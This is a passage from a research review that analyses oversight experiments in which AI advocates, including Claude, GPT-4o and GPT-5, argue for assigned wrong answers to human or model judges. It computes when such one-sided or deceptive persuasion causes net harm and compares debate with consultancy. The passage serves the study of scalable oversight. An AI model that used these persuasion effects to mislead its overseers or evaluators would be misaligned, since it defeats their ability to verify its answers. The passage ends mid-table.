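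The following calculation separates the time penalty from the loss due to misplaced confidence. It starts with a hypothetical judge who is as accurate as the real judges and always states that accuracy as their confidence.

| | Human advocate | GPT-4 advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Score if confidence always matched average accuracy | −0.83 | −0.72 |
| Time penalty | −0.15 to −0.20 | −0.16 to −0.21 |
| Misplaced confidence | −0.21 to −0.26 | −0.23 to −0.28 |
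| Actual average score | −1.24 | −1.16 |

The ranges allow for uncertainty about whether the opening round counts towards the time penalty. With human advocates, the time penalty alone roughly cancels the judges' gain in accuracy, and misplaced confidence then lowers their score clearly below −1. With GPT-4, the score falls below −1 only because of both losses together.

The experimenters chose the time penalty to stop judges from prolonging a session until they had seen most of the story. A smaller penalty would have made the result less unfavorable. The confidence loss is harder to dismiss, but it may come from very few sessions. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Five such verdicts among the 96 sessions with human advocates would account for the whole loss.

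These judges had a good chance to learn how advocates behave, because they saw the correct answer after every session and had been advocates themselves. But there were only about nine lone-advocate sessions per participant, far less practice than the trained model judges had.

### Should a liar deceive half the judges?

A sceptic could object that a 40% rate of deception is suspiciously low. If judges would otherwise be guessing, a dishonest advocate who wrote nothing should deceive half of them, so the liars' arguments apparently hurt their own case. On this view the liars argued badly, and the 74% is weak evidence of how judges would fare against a competent liar.

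But silence is also evidence. An honest advocate can quote from the story and has every reason to, so a judge who gets no argument should suspect that no good one exists and pick the other answer. Silence would deceive half the judges only if honest advocates were often silent too. A liar therefore has to say something, and the judge can keep asking for quotations that the story may not contain. Deceiving 40% of judges under these conditions may be a respectable result.

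The objection is still right that a liar could do much better, but 50% is the wrong benchmark. A liar whose sessions looked exactly like honest ones would win about 88% of the time, as often as honest advocates do and far more often than the human liars did. Judges would then be right in 88% of honest cases and 12% of dishonest ones, or half the time overall.

In 52% of the wrong verdicts with human advocates, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest advocate. Judges in these sessions saw only 5.8% of the story on average, so an advocate could hide much of it. Michael and colleagues expect this problem to grow with longer sources and more capable experts.

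The study did not measure the judges' accuracy without assistance, so it is unclear whether a perfect liar would do net harm. If the judges could have scored 60% alone, as unaided people did in the study by Khan and colleagues, a perfect liar would lower their accuracy by ten percentage points.

Net harm is very unlikely with the liars who actually took part. Judges were right in 60% of dishonest cases, so if they would have scored 50% alone, even the liars made them more accurate. If they would have scored 60% alone, the liars had no net effect, and the honest advocates corrected about 70% of the judges who would have been wrong. The advocates did net harm only if judges would have scored above 74% alone, which few people could do without seeing the story.

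### Claims that judges already have views about

Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 because people already have opinions about it, whereas judges have no beliefs to unlearn about science fiction stories. From 650 candidates, they selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. A typical claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. Someone with mainstream views about masks in general can still get that claim wrong.

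The advocate was GPT-4o, which had reference sources to cite. It argued over three rounds, during which the judge asked questions. The researchers also tested climate claims, but only with model judges.

Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions. According to the published counts, 85 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 79 from wrong to right. A difference of six among 164 changes is well within chance (p of about 0.7). One caption in the paper gives "p < 0.01" for the decline, which is inconsistent with these counts. The experiment is therefore no evidence that a lone advocate lowers accuracy for this group as a whole.

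The result changes when the judges are grouped by prior belief. The next table applies the net-harm formula to each group, assuming equal numbers of honest and dishonest advocates. A product above 1 predicts net harm.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 63.4% | 59.3% |
| Honest swing rate | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Dishonest swing rate | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Product of the three ratios | 1.36 | 0.79 |
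| Predicted change in accuracy | −5.0 points | +3.1 points |
| Actual change in accuracy | −7.5 points | +5.0 points |

The groups started with similar accuracy, and honest advocates corrected them at similar rates, but dishonest advocates talked sceptics out of right answers less often. Stubbornness alone doesn't explain this difference, because honest advocates would then also have corrected sceptics less often.

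Neither group's change is conclusive by itself. Among mainstream judges, 52 verdicts went from right to wrong and 35 went the other way, which gives a p-value of about 0.09. The p-value for the sceptics' gain is about 0.25. The 12.5-point gap between the groups is better supported, with a standard error of about six points. These calculations treat sessions as independent, although each person judged between six and seven on average, so they probably overstate the evidence somewhat.

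The formula underestimates the sceptics' gain mainly because it assumes that judges never abandon an answer the advocate supports, and some sceptics did. In 13 of the 47 sessions where the advocate defended a sceptic's wrong initial answer, the sceptic switched to the right one. Only 8 of the 67 sceptics who heard the advocate defend their right answer gave it up. These moves away from the advocate account for nearly half of the sceptics' net improvement. Perhaps some sceptics took the AI's agreement as a reason for doubt, or perhaps the arguments for false claims were poor enough to show that the claims were false.

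The change in accuracy also varied with how confident the judges were at the start. Among the least confident judges, accuracy rose from about 49% before the session to 56% after it. It barely changed among the moderately confident, from about 55% to 56%, and fell among the most confident, from about 68% to 63%. The starting figures are calculated from the final accuracy and the rates of good and bad changes that Rahman and colleagues report for each confidence level.

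The formula predicts this pattern. The most confident judges changed their minds least often, in either direction, but they also had more correct answers to lose than the other judges.

### Unfamiliar science and no sources

Carro and colleagues ran their experiment without sources or anything comparable to a verified quotation. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. In each session, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Its only advantage over the judge was that it knew more and argued better.

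About half of the participants started with a false general belief. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed, for instance, is likely to accept a false statement about how the United States regulated them. Each person judged only one session, so no one could learn from earlier ones.

Accuracy went from 51.25% before the session to 48.75% afterwards (p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). These percentages are consistent with 80 judges, 41 of them right before and 39 after, which would mean that two more judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

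A net change of two people is weak evidence of an effect. If these judges changed their answers as often as the COVID-19 judges did, about 30 of them switched, and the 95% confidence interval on the change runs from a loss of about 16 points to a gain of about 11. The study doesn't establish whether lone advocates harm human judges.

Judges' accuracy was near 50% without assistance and barely changed with the advocate, so the best estimate is that the advocate misled judges about as often as it corrected them.

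Debate did better with the same kind of participants, significantly raising judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. But those judges started ten points lower than the judges with a lone advocate, so they had more room to improve. Final accuracy under debate and with a lone advocate differed by nine points, with a standard error of nearly eight.

### More confidence without more accuracy

Carro and colleagues found that judges with a lone advocate became more confident but no more accurate. If a judge's accuracy stays at 50% while their stated confidence rises from 60% to 75%, for example, their Brier score worsens from 0.26 to 0.31. Anyone who uses that confidence to decide which verdicts to double-check will also check fewer of the wrong ones.

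Rahman and colleagues measured something similar by counting confidence in a right answer as positive and confidence in a wrong one as negative. With a lone advocate, mainstream judges moved 12.6 points away from the truth, a result on the edge of significance. Sceptics moved 6.9 points towards it, which could easily be due to chance. Under debate, both groups moved about 15 points towards the truth.

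Even the experienced judges in the QuALITY sessions misjudged their own accuracy. Their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points with a lone advocate, human or AI, and by 11 points in human debates. At confidence levels below 90%, they were overconfident after hearing a human lone advocate and underconfident after hearing two human debaters. Michael and colleagues report that judges found lone advocates harder to assess because they could not tell whether the advocate was lying outright or hiding something, but this doubt did not make the judges cautious enough.

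A likely reason is that a judge who hears only one side gets a coherent story whether or not it is true. In a debate, the opponent's objections give the judge a rough idea of how much there is to say against the story.

### Model judges on the same claims

Both later studies repeated their experiments with model judges, but only Carro and colleagues found significant net harm. Claude Sonnet 4, with no planted belief, lost about eight points with a lone advocate (p = 0.041). It also lost about six points under debate, which was just short of significance. One-sidedness may therefore not have been the main problem for a judge that started at about 85%.

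The researchers also told the same model to hold a true or a false general belief before it heard the advocate. Hearing the advocate lowered its overall accuracy from 51.5% to 48%, a change similar to the human result and also not significant. But accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the model was given the true belief, and rose from 11% to 21% when it was given the false one. The advocate was wrong half the time in both cases, but whether it helped depended on how accurate the model was without it.

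If both groups had the same swing rates, the formula gives an honest rate of about 27% and a dishonest rate of about 39%, so this judge would be easier to mislead than to correct. The same rates predict a loss of about 14 points for Claude Sonnet 4 without a planted belief, nearly twice the actual loss. A model seems harder to mislead when it gets the answer right unaided than when it is following an instruction to believe that answer. These judges were also instructed to revise their view if the arguments were strong enough, so some of them may have changed their answers out of obedience rather than because they were persuaded.

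Rahman and colleagues do not give a comparable before-and-after result for their model judges, so the formula cannot be applied. The small Qwen judge scored about 52% with a lone advocate, which is barely better than always accepting the advocate's answer and 19 points below its score in debate.

Their other comparison is a reason not to use model judges as a substitute for people. GPT-4o judged the same claims as the human participants, under the same procedure, and agreed with them in only 52.2% of the lone-advocate sessions. Two judges who are each right 60% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would agree about 52% of the time. Giving the model a participant's demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs raised agreement to 64.7%. In debates, agreement was about 68% even without those details. So when only one side was argued, GPT-4o and the participants were often misled by different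 things.

### Evidence that a judge can check

Unaided accuracy explains only part of the difference between the human studies. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, lone advocates raised accuracy from 60% to 78% among people who could not see the story. The judges in Carro and colleagues' study started at 51%, which left them more room to improve and less room to get worse, but their accuracy did not improve.

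The information gap should be considered together with what the judge can verify. In the story experiments, the advocate had a text the judge lacked, and software verified that its quotations were real. On COVID-19, the advocate cited sources, but the judge mostly had to trust its account of what they showed. On unfamiliar science, the advocate could offer only its own claims. The ratio of the dishonest to the honest swing rate rises across these settings, from roughly 0 for the human advocates in the QuALITY sessions (if judges would have scored 60% alone) to 0.68 for COVID-19 and about 1 for unfamiliar science.

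A wide information gap thus seems to help judges when the advocate must give them some of the information in a form they can trust. Otherwise, the gap mainly leaves judges unable to tell honest advocates from dishonest ones. This fits the finding that model judges did best when the advocate could offer only verified quotations.

Three studies cannot establish that verification made the difference, because much else varied along with it. The QuALITY judges had practice and saw feedback, while the judges of unfamiliar science had one short session each. Half of the science judges also held a false belief, which may be harder to shift than a guess. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream and sceptical judges faced the same advocate with the same kind of sources, yet accuracy rose in one group and fell in the other. The benefit of checkable evidence evidently also depends on the judge.

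## Human persuasion experiments with an unaided control group

To tell whether an advocate does net harm, researchers need to know how accurate comparable people are with honest advice, with dishonest advice and with none. The lone-advocate experiments on people described so far did not randomly assign any participants to answer the same questions alone, so they did not measure all three. Some persuasion researchers have included such a group, and others have varied how much reason people have to trust the speaker.

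### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. The paper first circulated as *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, with Schoenegger as lead author.

In the main study, 888 people took a quiz of ten questions about trivia, illusions and forecasts, each with two possible answers. Of these, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader during the quiz, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, and only the persuader saw which. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input "may or may not be helpful".

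Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting. Without that reward, the persuaders might have argued half-heartedly and made the AI look more persuasive by comparison.

A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 as the persuader and included a new unaided group. It replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, so its results should be compared only with those of its own unaided group.

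| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Truthful persuader | Deceptive persuader | Average with an even split | Break-even dishonest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 45% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 32% |

The last two columns are calculations from the published accuracies. With all three accuracies known, the break-even share is the gain from truthful advice divided by the gap between truthful and deceptive advice. For Claude, that is 12.2 ÷ 27.3. Unlike the earlier formula, this one does not depend on an assumption about what judges do when they already agree with the advocate.

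Human persuaders raised quiz takers' accuracy by 7.8 points when truthful and lowered it by 7.8 when deceptive, so with an even split between truthful and deceptive persuasion they made no difference on average. Claude was more persuasive than people, with quiz takers choosing its answer 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for human persuaders. With the same even split, Claude would leave quiz takers about 1.5 points less accurate than they were alone, but that loss is smaller than its standard error.

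A more persuasive advocate can leave judges better or worse off, depending on how often it argues for the wrong answer. Compared with a human persuader, Claude raised quiz takers' accuracy by 4.4 points when truthful and lowered it by 7.3 points when deceptive. Quiz takers would therefore do better with Claude than with a person only if fewer than about 38% of the arguments were for wrong answers. In an experiment where half the arguments are for wrong answers, accuracy can fall as persuasiveness increases, even if it would rise with a more honest mix.

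DeepSeek showed the clearest sign of net harm, a loss of 4.6 points, about twice its standard error. Yet on the question types that both studies used, it was not significantly more persuasive overall than the paid human persuaders. By the net-harm formula, DeepSeek did worse than Claude for two reasons of about equal weight. Its quiz takers knew more to begin with, and they were worse at telling its false arguments from its true ones.

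### A mismatch in the figures

Even this result is open to doubt, because two figures that should match do not. When a question has only two answers, anyone who follows a truthful persuader is right, so the rate at which people follow truthful persuaders should equal their accuracy. In the main study, people followed truthful Claude 88.6% of the time but were right 82.4% of the time. Calculating the break-even shares from how often people followed the persuader raises them to 54% for Claude and 73% for human persuaders.

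The accuracy figures are probably the better basis, because they include the unaided group on the same measure. But the cause of the mismatch is unclear. On the trivia and illusion questions, accuracy with human persuaders was three to four points lower than expected from how often people followed them. A similar mismatch in the DeepSeek figures would account for most of the 4.6-point loss. Claude's break-even share is lower than the human persuaders' on either measure, so that comparison is safer than the exact percentages.

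### Resistance within a session

Quiz takers became harder for Claude to mislead as the quiz went on. The rate at which they followed its deceptive arguments fell by 1.6 percentage points per question, while the rate for truthful arguments fell by 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. From the first question to the tenth, these declines total about 14 points and four points. With equal numbers of truthful and deceptive arguments, average accuracy should therefore have risen by about five points. If unaided accuracy stayed constant, Claude did net harm early on and perhaps none by the end.

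Resistance to human persuaders did not change. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's style may have become less effective as people saw more of it. Claude wrote an average of 70 words per chat, while human persuaders wrote 14, and a language model used to code the chats found more repeated rhetorical patterns in Claude's. Claude also used more absolute words such as "completely", which statistically accounted for part of its advantage. That advantage may not hold in other settings, since *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the variation between studies to their context.

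### Whether trust follows an advisor's record

The break-even calculation treats people's accuracy with honest and dishonest advice as fixed, but someone who knew that an advocate was usually wrong might follow its advice less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people do this.

Participants answered 30 hard two-answer questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor and could change their answers. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer and allowed to lie. Participants read that the advisor "may not always be correct" and that they should think critically. The instructions in the first experiment did not mention that the advisor was an AI or that its answers were assigned.

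In the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants then adopted the advisor's answer.

| Experiment and advisor | Told the correct answers? | Always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: AI | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
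| 2: AI | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3: one-line hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

These experiments had no group that answered the questions twice without an advisor. The baseline was each participant's own first answer, and some people would have changed their minds anyway.

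In Experiment 1, the 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. They trusted a bad advisor less, but 61% still adopted its answer after watching it fail four times in a row. In a survey afterwards, they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. So many switched partly because they had felt especially unsure about the final question. The researchers estimated from the students' stated confidence that about 40% would have switched by chance.

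The advisor was right on the final question for half of the participants. It persuaded 76% of people when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference well within what chance could produce. Accuracy on that question went from 51% to 47%, so the advisor changed most people's answers without making them more accurate.

In Experiment 2, another 128 students went through the same procedure without learning the correct answers, and the advisor was as persuasive after four wrong answers as after four right ones.

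These students noticed some of the advisor's errors. They had felt sure about the first four questions, and when the advisor disagreed with them on those, they adopted 83% of the always-right advisor's answers but only 53% of the always-wrong advisor's. They rejected many false claims but did not trust the advisor any less afterwards. The researchers suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

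In Liu and colleagues' study, by contrast, quiz takers followed Claude less often after they had remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. The rate fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. This may be because people who resist so firmly are more sceptical from the start, but the same comparison with human persuaders shows no drop. Perhaps people keep closer track of a partner's errors when they are paid for right answers, as these quiz takers were and Jones and colleagues' participants were not.

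**Experiment 3.** This experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and made persuasion harder. The final question was the one each student had most confidently answered correctly, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, the advisor's good record raised the chance that a student would give up the correct answer from 21% to 67%. Without feedback, the record again had no significant effect.

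Some students saw only a one-line hint that stated an answer without reasons. Hints changed far fewer minds than conversations did, but a hint's past accuracy mattered in much the same way as an advisor's. This suggests that students were learning how reliable a signal was, and that rapport with the advisor added little. The hints also roughly indicate how many students would have switched anyway, since only 6% gave up their answer for a hint that had been wrong four times.

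In Experiment 4, the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The judges were adults recruited online, and they always received feedback. Nobody told them which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 identified it as an AI.

Over all five conversations, judges chose GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and the human advisor's 65%. A good record helped GPT-5 a great deal but barely helped human advisors, probably in part because they often could not explain the right answer. When defending a true answer, human advisors made false statements, such as that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall, in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5.

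Judges were initially right on half of the final questions. GPT-5 persuaded 78% of judges when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which implies that judges ended up about 57.5% accurate. Human advisors persuaded 65% and 33%, which implies 66% accuracy. As in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, judges did worse with the more persuasive advocate but still better than they had done alone. However, the gap between the two kinds of advisor could be due to chance, and some of the improvement could come from thinking about the question a second time.

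### Trust that starts too high

When GPT-5 disagreed with participants in the first conversation, 83% adopted its answer, compared with 50% for a human advisor. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a good advisor. A good record could raise GPT-5's rate only a little, and a bad record lowered it only when participants learned the correct answers. This resembles the earlier model of misplaced trust, in which a judge who overestimates how often the advocate is honest does worse than with no advocate.

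That model also suggested that judges could protect themselves by knowing which of their answers were guesses. In the pooled conversations where the advisor's record could not distort the comparison, confidence helped, but only partly. Among participants who were 50% confident, the advisor misled 82% of those who were right and corrected 83% of those who were wrong. Among those who were 90% confident, it misled 60% of those who were right and corrected 77% of those who were wrong.

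The net-harm formula, applied to the second pair of rates, shows that this gives little protection. With an even split, such an advisor would lower the accuracy of anyone who would score above about 56% alone. Participants who were at least 90% confident were close to that break-even point. They were right only 55% of the time because the researchers had picked questions that mislead intuition.

### Explanations and bare verdicts

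Part of an advocate's influence comes from naming an answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, separated this effect from that of giving reasons. 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from GPT-3, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only a verdict of true or false, and others also saw a short explanation. About half of the feedback was deceptive, which participants learned only at the end.

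A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. A deceptive explanation added 0.32 and 0.72 points to these shifts. The regression appears to compare deceptive feedback with honest feedback, so the verdict figures probably overstate how far people moved from their first ratings. Those ratings are the only unaided measurement, because everyone in the experiment received feedback. However, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), a summary of the project, reports that deceptive reasoning made people believe false information more than they had without AI.

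Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, changing ratings by 0.40 points more on true headlines and 0.29 more on false ones. This does not establish that people are easier to mislead than to correct, because someone who has rated a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it. If most initial ratings were on the correct side of the midpoint, deceptive explanations would move ratings further even if both kinds were equally convincing. Calculating net harm would require knowing how many ratings crossed the midpoint in each direction.

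In some explanations, the conclusion did not follow from the premises. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less with these explanations than with logically valid ones. People can thus detect some bad arguments without knowing the facts, though an advocate could avoid detection by reasoning validly from a false premise. When a false headline came with a deceptive explanation, participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline believed it slightly more than others did.

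### Knowing that a speaker is one-sided

A judge who knows that an advocate is presenting only one side could allow for what the advocate leaves out. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this. Students read about six legal disputes, such as one in which a drugstore had a union representative arrested for trespassing. They then predicted how many of 20 other students, who had read both sides, would vote for the plaintiff.

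Most of the students first judged two cases from a neutral background statement alone, which gives an unaided comparison. They then judged two cases with the plaintiff's arguments added and two with the defendant's, in either order. A separate group, the jurors, read both sides of all six cases, voted, and made the same predictions as the students. The arguments contained no facts beyond those in the background, and the instructions repeatedly reminded students that the jurors had seen more than they had.

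| What students read | Average prediction (votes for plaintiff) | Average error (share of jurors) | Width of 90% range (jurors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 10.3 | 0.21 | 10.8 |
| Plaintiff's arguments | 12.3 | 0.22 | 10.5 |
| Defendant's arguments | 9.5 | 0.18 | 10.3 |
| Both sides | 11.3 | 0.18 | 11.1 |

The students leaned towards whichever side they had read, even though they knew it was only one side. But this bias did not make their guesses less accurate overall, since their average error was 0.20 with one side's arguments and 0.21 with only the background. Students given only the background were already poor at guessing how jurors would vote, so the arguments could not reduce their accuracy much.

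Students who read one side also gave narrower ranges than those who read both, meaning that they were more confident. They were also slightly more confident than they had been with no arguments, but that comparison is less reliable because the background-only cases always came first and these students' ranges narrowed as they worked through the cases.

Brenner and colleagues also found a simple way to reduce the bias. In a later experiment, they asked some students to rate, before making their prediction, how strong they expected the other side's arguments to be. The gap between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's shrank from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. These students could easily imagine the missing side because the case background contained all the facts. A judge who has never seen the advocate's source would find this much harder.

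### When the advisor admits a conflict of interest

In the legal experiment, the arguments were already written, so the speakers could not react to the warning, but a real advisor can. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) studied advisors who stood to gain from misleading the people they advised. When the advisors disclosed this conflict, people still discounted the advice too little. Disclosure also led advisors to exaggerate more, because they felt freer to mislead after giving a warning and because they expected people to discount what they said. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both motives in further experiments.

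These findings come from comparing disclosed conflicts of interest with undisclosed ones. They don't show that biased advice leaves judges worse off than no advice, because disclosure can make the advice worse without making it worse than none. They do show one way a warning can fail. If a judge takes 10 points off every estimate and the advisor, expecting this, adds 20, the judge ends up further from the truth than without the warning.

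A language model may learn to overstate its arguments if training rewards it for persuading a judge who discounts them, even if it doesn't feel licensed to exaggerate.

Other experiments have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that many of these experiments made it unrealistically clear that the advisor was lying on purpose. The same objection applies to some oversight experiments, in which the judge knows that an advocate has been assigned the wrong answer half the time. That warning is far more exact than a notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. Experiments with such clear warnings may therefore underestimate how far people follow bad advice in ordinary use.

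### From quizzes to oversight

In the quiz and reasoning experiments, the judge and advocate saw the same question, and the advocate had no hidden document to quote. The results are most relevant to tasks where the two differ in knowledge or skill, and are a poor guide to tasks like QuALITY, where only the advocate can read the story.

Low stakes are a less serious limitation than they seem. People with little at stake may be careless and accept any advice more readily, but if carelessness raises the honest and dishonest swing rates by the same proportion, the break-even dishonest share stays the same. The advocate then does more good below that share and more harm above it. Higher stakes would change the break-even point only if they made people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. That is plausible when people have time to check, but conversations in Jones and colleagues' first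 experiment averaged 1.2 minutes, and the researchers forbade outside sources.

The advocates may also have been weaker than current ones. On the questions used in all four experiments, GPT-4.5 gave up its assigned false answer in 4.6% of conversations, while GPT-5 never did.

People adjusted their trust reliably only when someone told them the correct answers, which supervisors often won't have. Supervisors could instead see the system's record on questions with known answers, but that record protects them only if the system is about as honest on the questions nobody can check. If it is less honest there, the record makes its false answers more persuasive. In the third experiment, students who had seen proof that the advisor was right four times gave up a correct answer in 67% of cases, compared with 38% among students who had the same kind of conversations without the proof. The gap is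 about three standard errors.

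## Studies in which the advocate chooses its own answer

In most experiments so far, researchers told the advocate which answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A real assistant defends the answer it chooses, which is often right. In 2024 Fabien Roger proposed a procedure closer to this, called open consultancy. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, the model picks a side and justifies it, an evaluator estimates how likely that side is to be correct, and training rewards the model for a high estimate.

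Letting the advocate choose its answer can make the judge much more accurate or much less. Suppose that on every question, the best argument for the true answer leaves the judge 80% confident in it, and the best argument for the false answer leaves the judge 60% confident in that one. An advocate assigned a side at random convinces the judge either way, so the judge is right half the time. An advocate that chooses its side to make the judge as confident as possible always defends the true answer, so the judge is always right. But if false answers were slightly easier to defend, this advocate would always choose them, and the judge would always be wrong.

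### Whether half is the right share

Elasky and colleagues object that forcing a model to defend an answer it would not have chosen can make consultancy look weaker than it is. Kenton and colleagues keep the even split between right and wrong answers because, as Michael and colleagues argued, it represents a worst case in which human feedback cannot distinguish the two.

Letting the advocate choose its answer also has a drawback as a test, because a judge who always believes the advocate is right as often as the advocate is. Such a judge scores well as long as models are mostly truthful. If a later model chose wrongly 40% of the time, the same judge would score 60%, and no one could have predicted the drop from the earlier result.

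The average dishonest share may also understate how often a supervisor meets wrong answers, because someone who accepts routine answers and examines only the doubtful ones will see a higher proportion of wrong ones. An even split between right and wrong answers is a reasonable stress test for that job, but a poor estimate of how often a typical user hears a case for a wrong answer.

### When judge and advocate make the same mistakes

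Letting the advocate choose its own answer changes the calculation as well as the value of *p*. The basic formula relied on random assignment to spread the advocate's wrong answers evenly across questions, but an advocate that chooses for itself will probably make mistakes on hard questions, where the judge is also likely to be wrong.

Let *G* be the share of questions on which the advocate is right and the judge alone would be wrong, and *L* the share on which the advocate is wrong and the judge alone would be right. Only these questions can change the judge's accuracy, if judges keep their answer whenever the advocate agrees with it. The formula becomes

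change in accuracy = *hG* − *dL*

The difference *G* − *L* equals the advocate's accuracy minus the judge's, or (1 − *p*) − *a*, because the questions both answer correctly cancel out. Shared errors shrink *G* and *L* by the same amount.

The next table uses invented numbers. The judge scores 80% alone, and the advocate chooses the correct answer 85% of the time. In one column the judge and the advocate make independent errors, and in the other they make mostly the same errors.

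| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68% | 78% |
| Only the advocate right (*G*) | 17% | 7% |
| Only the judge right (*L*) | 12% | 2% |
| Both wrong | 3% | 13% |
| Accuracy with advocate if *h* = 0.6, *d* = 0.3 | 86.6% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy with advocate if *h* = 0.6, *d* = 0.6 | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy with advocate if *h* = 0.4, *d* = 0.7 | 78.4% | 81.4% |

A judge who discriminates well gains more when its errors are independent of the advocate's, and can end up more accurate than the advocate. Overlap between their errors makes no difference for a judge who is as easy to mislead as to correct. The advocate causes net harm only in the last row, where the errors are independent and the judge is much easier to mislead than to correct.

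More generally, an advocate that is more accurate than the judge can do net harm only if *d* is greater than *h*. Avoiding net harm thus requires much less of the judge than under an even split, where someone who scores 80% alone loses accuracy unless *h* is at least four times *d*.

The protection disappears if the judge is more accurate than the advocate. Suppose the judge scores 85% and the advocate 80%, with *h* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.3. If their errors are independent, *G* is 12% and *L* is 17%, and accuracy rises by 2.1 points. If they share most of their errors, so that *G* is 2% and *L* is 7%, accuracy falls by 0.9 points, because the advocate can correct few of the judge's errors but can still talk the judge out of some correct answers.

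In the second column, the judge and advocate agree on a wrong answer 13% of the time. Hearing a confident case for that answer can only make the judge surer of it, a harm that accuracy does not measure.

### Judges who follow right and wrong choices alike

Kenton and colleagues tested free choice using only existing lone-advocate sessions. They kept those in which the assigned side matched the answer the advocate model gave when asked directly. On tasks with a hidden text, the model had read the text before answering.

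The first version of their results, from July 2024, had a bug that selected sessions by the weak judge's own direct answer instead of the advocate's. In those sessions, the advocate defended the answer the judge would have given anyway, so *G* and *L* were both close to zero and the advocate had almost nothing to correct. Fixing the bug raised the judges' accuracy, and weak judges were then about as accurate as the advocate model answering directly.

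In the corrected results, the advocate convinced judges equally well whether or not it had chosen the correct answer, so judges were very accurate when it was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Such a judge would lose accuracy by rejecting the advocate's answers at random if the advocate is right more than half the time.

The weaker judges show no sign of net harm here. They knew less than the advocate, Gemini Pro 1.5, and following it brought them close to its level. When Gemini Pro 1.5 judged a copy of itself on questions both could see, the advocate defended the answer that the judge model also gave alone. Apart from random variation between runs, such an advocate can neither correct the judge nor mislead it. The same model did significantly worse with a lone advocate on the image questions when sides were assigned, because half of those advocates were defending an answer the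 experimenters had chosen.

When sides were assigned, judges did better with debate than with a lone advocate on all three types of task. That advantage disappeared when the model chose the answer it preferred, with one debater defending that choice and the other opposing it. Judges noticed wrong choices much more often than they did with a lone advocate, but they also rejected more right ones. Overall, they were less accurate than with the lone advocate on the hidden-text tasks and about equally accurate on the others.

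Kenton and colleagues still consider the lone advocate the riskier source of training feedback. A judge who approves right and wrong choices at the same rate rewards the advocate's mistakes as much as its successes. Their design cannot show what the advocate would learn from such feedback. The advocate chose its best guess at the answer, so its wrong choices reflect what it did not know and are not evidence of whether it is willing to mislead.

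### Judging a solution with and without its defence

The programming and puzzle study by Elasky and colleagues (May 2026) tests judges whose verdicts could serve as rewards in training. In one format, the judge sees only the problem and the stronger model's solution. In another, the judge also reads two rounds of speeches in which the model defends its solution. Both formats use the same solutions, so the difference in results is the effect of the defence.

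The answer-only judge is the right baseline for this task. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the abstract puzzles but judged 75.8% of the solutions correctly, since checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

The table gives each kind of mistake as a share of all solutions, first with the answer only and then with the defence.

| Advocate and judge | All wrong verdicts | Wrong solutions accepted | Right solutions rejected |
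|---|---|---|---|
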